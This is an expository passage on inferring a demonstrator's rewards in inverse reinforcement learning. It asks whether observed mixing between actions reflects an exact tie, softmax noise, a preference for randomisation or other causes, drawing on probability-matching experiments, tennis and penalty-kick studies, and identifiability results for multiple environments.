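Psychologists have studied such choices for decades, often by asking participants to predict repeatedly which of two outcomes will come next. Koehler and James, in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, describe a case in which green comes up on 75% of trials and red on 25%. If the trials are independent, the best strategy is to predict green every time, which is right 75% of the time. Many people instead predict green on about 75% of trials and red on the rest. This strategy, called probability matching,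 is right on only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of trials.

Predicting green pays three times as often as the other prediction, but a learner who assumed exact optimality would conclude that these people value the two predictions equally.

Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize*, found strong evidence of matching even though they paid participants real money to guess the outcome of a two-way lottery. The tendency to randomise differed between payoff environments and was related to participants' wealth.

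The softmax model correctly infers that green is the better prediction, but a single temperature doesn't reproduce matching. With a prize of 1 for each correct guess, matching at 75% requires a τ of about 0.46, and matching at 90% requires about 0.36. The quadratic penalty reproduces matching for any outcome probabilities if its weight τ equals the prize, because the best choice probabilities then equal the outcome probabilities. But if people kept matching after the prize doubled, the weight would have to double too, which would look more like a rule of thumb than a fixed dislike of concentrated choices.

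One objection is that participants may not believe the trials are independent. Koehler and James discuss a proposal by Gaissmaier and Schooler that matching may be "smart", because outcomes outside the laboratory often follow patterns. If the sequence green, green, green, red kept repeating, someone who spotted the pattern would predict green 75% of the time and always be right. That person wouldn't be mixing, because the previous outcomes would determine each prediction.

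This defence is much weaker when participants can see how chance produces the outcomes. In *Probability matching and statistical naïveté*, Barlow, Doan and colleagues (2025) use a spinner with seven green and three purple sections. When predicting ten spins, many people choose green mostly but not always. Barlow and colleagues argue that people often do this because they don't understand the statistics. In *Banking on a Bad Bet*, James and Koehler link matching on a similar ten-sided die to expecting seven greens and three reds in ten rolls. People who predict seven greens and three reds get 5.8 guesses right on average, while those who always predict green get 7.

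*Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* disputes that probability matching is the usual behaviour of humans and other primates. It also describes "over-matching", in which someone chooses the better option more often than it pays but still not always. Anyone who sometimes picks an option that they know pays less often is still a counterexample to the forced tie, whether they pick it 30% of the time or 10%.

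### Serves and penalty kicks

Professional sport provides better evidence that mixed options tie. A tennis player serves to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver tries to guess which. In a mixed equilibrium, the server must win equally often in both directions. The share of points won in each direction measures this directly, so we don't have to infer it from how often the server chooses each one.

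Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, recorded 3,026 first serves to the left or right in ten matches between top male players. They compared the two directions separately for each player and each side of the court he served from, which gave 40 comparisons. They measured who won the point, so the results also reflect play after the serve. Servers won 64% of points after serving left and 65% after serving right. Only one of the 40 comparisons showed a difference at the 5% significance level, and chance alone would produce about two.

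Walker and Wooders applied the same test to an earlier laboratory experiment by O'Neill, in which 25 pairs of people played a card game 105 times for a nickel a round. Ten of the 50 players had significantly unequal win rates, and the joint test rejected equality overwhelmingly. So the tie held for professionals but not for people who were new to their game. Even the professionals switched direction too often to be perfectly random.

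Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, collected 1,417 penalty kicks in football and tested the 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers with at least 30 kicks each. The kickers aimed at their natural side 60% of the time, scoring on 83% of those kicks and 81% of the others. Three of the 42 players had significantly different success rates on the two sides, against about two expected by chance. The players' choices showed no sign of excessive switching.

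A test on one player can easily miss a real difference, though. If a player takes 40 kicks, 16 to one side and 24 to the other, and scores on about 80% of them, the scoring rates on the two sides must differ by about 25 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) also point out in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* that kickers face different goalkeepers, so one player's kicks may not all belong to the same game.

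Gauriot and colleagues used ball-tracking data on nearly 500,000 serves from over 3,000 tennis matches. For men, they still couldn't reject equal win rates for the server's two options. For women, the fit was weaker and depended on the receiver's rank. Win rates were consistent with a tie against receivers ranked in the upper half, but they clearly rejected a tie against those in the lower half. This makes sense because the receiver's guesses make those options equal. A receiver who guards one side too much leaves the server with a better option on the other.

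In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) divided the serves more finely. They added serves aimed at the receiver's body and accounted for the score and the directions of the previous two serves. For most of the elite players they studied, they rejected the hypothesis that every serve direction gave the same chance of winning. They estimate that Rafael Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing the best direction each time.

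If every point in a game were alike, that would mean winning about 71% of points instead of 59%, far too large a difference to call a near-tie. The estimate assumes Djokovic wouldn't adapt, and Anderson and colleagues expect a receiver eventually would. But in equilibrium, a temporary change of direction shouldn't help even against a receiver who doesn't adapt.

*Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) shows how a pooled comparison can hide such differences. It covers ten of the best male servers from 2010 to 2015. With all points pooled, win rates did not differ significantly, much as Walker and Wooders had found. When the researchers separated points at or near break point, where the server could lose the game, from the rest, win rates were clearly unequal. Players also used their best serves more often on those points. In the 1980 Wimbledon final, John McEnroe split his serves from one side of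 the court almost evenly between two directions overall, but at one dangerous score he used one of them only 20% of the time.

Saving a good serve may be sensible if receivers learn to return it, so this doesn't prove that the players made mistakes. It does show that the learner has to compare options within the right state. If a server chooses differently at different scores, a learner who ignores the score will misjudge how the server is mixing.

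Anderson and colleagues attribute most of the lost wins to mistaken beliefs. The players serve close to optimally given what they seem to believe about their own and their opponents' strengths. A server can therefore believe two directions are equally good when one actually wins more points. Measured payoffs can show that two options aren't equally good, but they can't rule out that the demonstrator believes they are.

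Players may also want something besides winning. In *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, Dupuy (2026) studies how much risk servers take and lets them value a point won in a rally differently from one won by the serve alone. Of 151 professionals, 119 appear to put extra weight on winning rallies, and for 76 of them the effect is statistically significant. Without this preference, the share of points they win on serve would rise by about 0.4 percentage points, and the share of matches they win by about 2.4 percentage points.

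Dupuy assumes that players maximise perfectly, so any departure from the best winning strategy must reflect a preference. Earlier work by Klaassen and Magnus on the same choice treated such departures as inefficiency. An independent measure of payoffs can therefore distinguish preference from inefficiency only if it covers everything the demonstrator cares about. This is fairly plausible in a laboratory game that pays a fixed prize per correct guess, but less certain in professional sport.

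### Adding a small bonus

A learner that can't measure the payoffs may still be able to change one. Suppose the demonstrator is exactly optimal and the tie at X is real. A bonus of 0.05 each time the demonstrator leaves X makes leaving strictly better, so it should go from leaving 10% of the time to leaving every time. A bonus of 0.001 would have the same effect.

A softmax demonstrator would respond much less. Suppose we keep the simple guess of 1 for each step at X and 0 for each step at Y, make staying at Y impossible, and use the temperature of 0.233 found earlier. A bonus of 0.05 then raises the probability of leaving from 10% to only 12%. In a problem with a single state, a bonus of b multiplies the odds of the favoured action by e^(b/τ), so the response is small whenever the bonus is small compared with the temperature τ.

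It is better to try several bonus sizes, because a single size can mislead. If τ were 0.005, a bonus of 0.05 would multiply the odds by about 22,000, and the learner would see what looked like a complete switch. If the bonus is too small for the demonstrator to notice, a real tie may appear to survive it. With a real tie, every noticeable bonus should have the same effect, while with noise the effect should grow with the bonus.

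A demonstrator with a limit on average cost responds differently to a bonus. In the earlier machine example, action A's payoff is 1 higher than B's, but the demonstrator may use A only 30% of the time. Adding 0.05 to either action's payoff doesn't change its behavior, because A is still better and still limited to 30%. A learner who sees no response to a noticeable bonus should therefore suspect a constraint.

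An opponent can also hide the effect by adapting. If the guard in the warehouse example receives 0.1 for each night spent checking the front, the guard at first has a reason to go there every night. Once both have adapted, the guard checks the front as often as before, and the thief tries it 22.5% of the time instead of 25%.

Hidden information is harder to distinguish from noise this way. In Singh and colleagues' example with two indistinguishable states, a bonus of 0.1 for action A moves the optimal probability of choosing A from 50% to 52.5%. This small shift looks like a softmax response, although the demonstrator makes no mistakes. Letting the demonstrator see which state it is in would be a better test, because the mixing should then stop.

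### Repeated questions and paid coin tosses

Economists have come close to this test by asking people to choose between lotteries several times. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, working paper 2015, published 2017) compares three explanations of inconsistent answers: people's tastes may vary from moment to moment, they may make mistakes, or they may randomise deliberately.

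In one part of the experiment, subjects met the same question again after many others. In another, they answered it three times in a row and knew in advance that it would repeat. In each part, a large majority gave different answers to the same question, and subjects who did so in one part tended to do so in the other. Changing tastes do not easily explain why someone would answer identical questions differently within a minute. Agranov and Ortoleva take the results as evidence for deliberate randomisation.

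Indifference could still explain these answers, because someone who values two lotteries equally has no reason to choose consistently. For some questions, Agranov and Ortoleva therefore also let subjects pay a small fee to have a computerised coin toss choose between the two lotteries. The fee works like a bonus for choosing either lottery directly. An exactly indifferent subject should refuse to pay it, since picking either lottery is free and just as good. Anyone who pays must value the coin toss more than either lottery, by at least the fee.

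Choosing a free coin toss is weaker evidence of a tie. In an experiment by Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker, 53% of subjects let a free coin toss decide for them, and 28% chose different lotteries when they faced the same choice twice. Both results are compatible with either indifference or a taste for randomness.

Feldman and Rehbeck (2022) let people choose mixtures of lotteries directly. Many preferred to mix in ways expected utility theory rules out. Under that theory, as under a linear reward, a mixture is never strictly better than all of its parts. People who liked mixing in this task also tended to vary their answers to repeated questions.

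The forced tie therefore doesn't apply to such people, whose two lotteries may be worth different amounts.

Later experiments give conflicting evidence about how common this is. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) replicated the inconsistent answers and found that neither task difficulty nor mental load explained them. Subjects tended to randomise when prominent features of the lotteries, such as the chances of the best and worst outcomes, favoured different options. But Adeney, whose experiment separates three explanations of why people choose mixtures, attributes most of the mixing to stochastic choice, and little to either a real preference for mixtures or an inability to compare the options.

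None of these experiments tests whether people stop mixing completely when one lottery gains a series of small bonuses. The results make it unlikely that exact indifference explains all the mixing, but they don't show how many people have a real tie.

### Changing the discount factor or the transitions

A change in the environment can break a tie without any change to the rewards. The earlier rewards of 1 for staying at X, 1.5 for leaving and 0 for either action at Y produce a tie only at a discount factor of 0.5. Staying is better by 0.1 when the discount factor is 0.6, and leaving is better by about 0.07 when it is 0.4. An exactly optimal demonstrator with these rewards should therefore stop leaving X at 0.6 and leave at every opportunity at 0.4.

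Cao and colleagues note that exactly optimal behavior is generally not smooth. An optimal agent's choice jumps when the rewards, discount factor or transitions pass a threshold, while softmax probabilities change gradually. The table compares an exact tie with three sets of rewards that fit the same record at 0.5 under the softmax model.

| Discount factor | Exact tie | Softmax with a near-tie | Softmax with the simple guess | Softmax with r = τ log π |
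|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | leaves 100% | 41% | 14% | 10% |
| 0.5 | any mixture | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.6 | leaves 0% | 1.5% | 7% | 10% |

The near-tie case assigns a reward of 1 for staying at X, about 1.39 for leaving X and 0 at Y, with a temperature of 0.05. It comes closest to the pattern of an exact tie, and the two would be hard to tell apart at an even lower temperature. As with the bonus, several small changes are more informative than one large one.

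The last column shows that an unchanged mixture does not refute the softmax model. It doesn't refute exact optimality either, but it leaves very few rewards consistent with it. If an exactly optimal demonstrator mixes at X under discount factors of both 0.5 and 0.6, the tie equation must hold at both, which leaves only the rewards that are equal for the three actions it uses.

A designer can set a machine's discount factor directly. With people, an experimenter can lower the effective discount factor by adding a risk that the task ends after each step. If the task continues with probability 0.8, a discount factor of 0.5 becomes 0.4. If some of the original discount comes from such a risk, reducing the risk raises the effective discount factor.

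The experimenter could also change the transitions. Suppose the move from Y back to X fails one time in five, and the demonstrator has to try again. Under the rewards of the exact tie, leaving X is now worth about 0.06 less than staying, so the demonstrator should never leave. Under the softmax model with the simple guess, it should leave 8% of the time instead of 10%.

These predictions assume that the demonstrator knows about the change and has had time to adapt. A driver who still takes the old route on the first morning of a road closure may not have heard about it, so the learner should wait until the behaviour has settled. The change must also leave the rewards and the temperature as they were, or the learner will be comparing two different demonstrators.

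### Recovering the reward from two environments

Changing the environment can also help the learner recover the reward itself. If a softmax demonstrator leaves X with probability p and can't stay at Y, its rewards must satisfy

[r(X, stay) − r(X, move)] + γ[r(X, stay) − r(Y, move)] = τ[(1 + γ) ln(1 − p) − ln p].

At one discount factor, this is one equation in two unknowns, the differences in brackets. A second discount factor gives a second equation, and the two equations together determine both differences if τ is known.

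If the probability of leaving X falls from 10% to 6.8% when the discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the first difference is zero and the second is about 4.3τ. This demonstrator dislikes being at Y but is indifferent to leaving X itself. If the probability stays at 10%, the first difference is 2.2τ and the second is −0.1τ. This demonstrator dislikes the act of leaving X and is nearly indifferent to being at Y. The two demonstrators behave identically at a discount factor of 0.5.

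Cao and colleagues prove the general result for two softmax demonstrators who share a reward but have different discount factors or transitions. If the two environments differ enough, the observed policies determine the reward up to an added constant, unless no reward fits both policies.

That last possibility makes the softmax model testable. If the demonstrator uses both actions in both states, its policies at two discount factors give four numbers, while the reward has only three unknowns once we ignore the constant, so the model can fail to fit. If staying at Y is impossible, two discount factors are just enough to determine the reward, and the learner needs a third to test the model. In the first of the two cases above, the model predicts that the demonstrator will leave 14% of the time at a discount factor of 0.4, so it is wrong if the demonstrator leaves every time.

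*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano et al., 2022) gives a rank test for whether two environments differ enough to identify the reward. Let T¹_a and T²_a be the transition matrices of action a in the first and second environments, and let γ₁ and γ₂ be the corresponding discount factors. The test places I − γ₁T¹_a and I − γ₂T²_a side by side for each action, then stacks the results for all actions into one matrix. The reward can be recovered up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The paper also extends the test to any number of demonstrators.

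The condition is simpler when only the discount factor changes. The learner subtracts each other action's transition matrix from the first action's and stacks the differences into one matrix, which must have rank |S| − 1. In the two-state example with all four state-action pairs available, the matrix for staying minus the matrix for moving has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Its rank is 1, as required, so two discount factors are enough. If both actions led to the same next state, the difference would be zero, and the learner would learn nothing about the reward from changing the discount factor.

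Even when the condition holds, small errors in the observed policy can cause large errors in the reward. The calculation for X divides by the difference between the discount factors, which is only 0.1. If the demonstrator leaves 6.8% of the time when the discount factor is 0.6, but the learner estimates 8%, the second difference falls from 4.3τ to 2.5τ. Such an error is quite possible even after 1,000 visits to X. Cao and colleagues likewise note that the stability of their theorem depends on how sensitive the equations are to errors. More widely spaced discount factors make the calculation less sensitive.

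Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state changes regardless of what the demonstrator does, the reward can't be recovered, even up to a constant, however many environments the learner uses. For example, a demonstrator may enjoy sunny days, but since it can't influence the weather, this preference never affects its choices. This ambiguity doesn't affect a test for a tie, because a bonus for sunshine adds the same amount to the value of every action available that day.

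Some learners don't need to recover the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which any reward that fits two observed demonstrators leads to the right policy in a third environment, even if the reward remains ambiguous. But their results and those of Cao and colleagues assume a demonstrator with an entropy bonus, so they don't apply to an exactly optimal demonstrator, whose choice between staying and leaving shows only which is better, not by how much.

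### Predictions for each test

The table gives the expected results when the demonstrator knows the payoffs and has adapted to any change. For a record that pools several people, the predictions apply when each person strictly prefers one action.

| Explanation of the mixing | Known payoffs | Small bonus for one option | Small change in discount or transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tie | equal | complete switch to that option | complete switch, unless the tie survives the change |
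| Noise | usually higher for the more frequent option | slight shift | gradual shift or none |
| Taste for randomness | can be unequal | slight shift; may pay a fee to keep mixing | gradual shift or none |
| Limit on average cost | higher for the rationed option | usually no change | changes only as far as the limit requires |
| Responsive opponent | equal against the opponent's current behaviour | the opponent's mixture changes instead | changes if the opponent's incentives change |
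| States that look alike | equal only on average across those states | slight shift | gradual shift |
| Several people in one record | each person's own choice is better for them | a few people switch completely | a few people switch completely |
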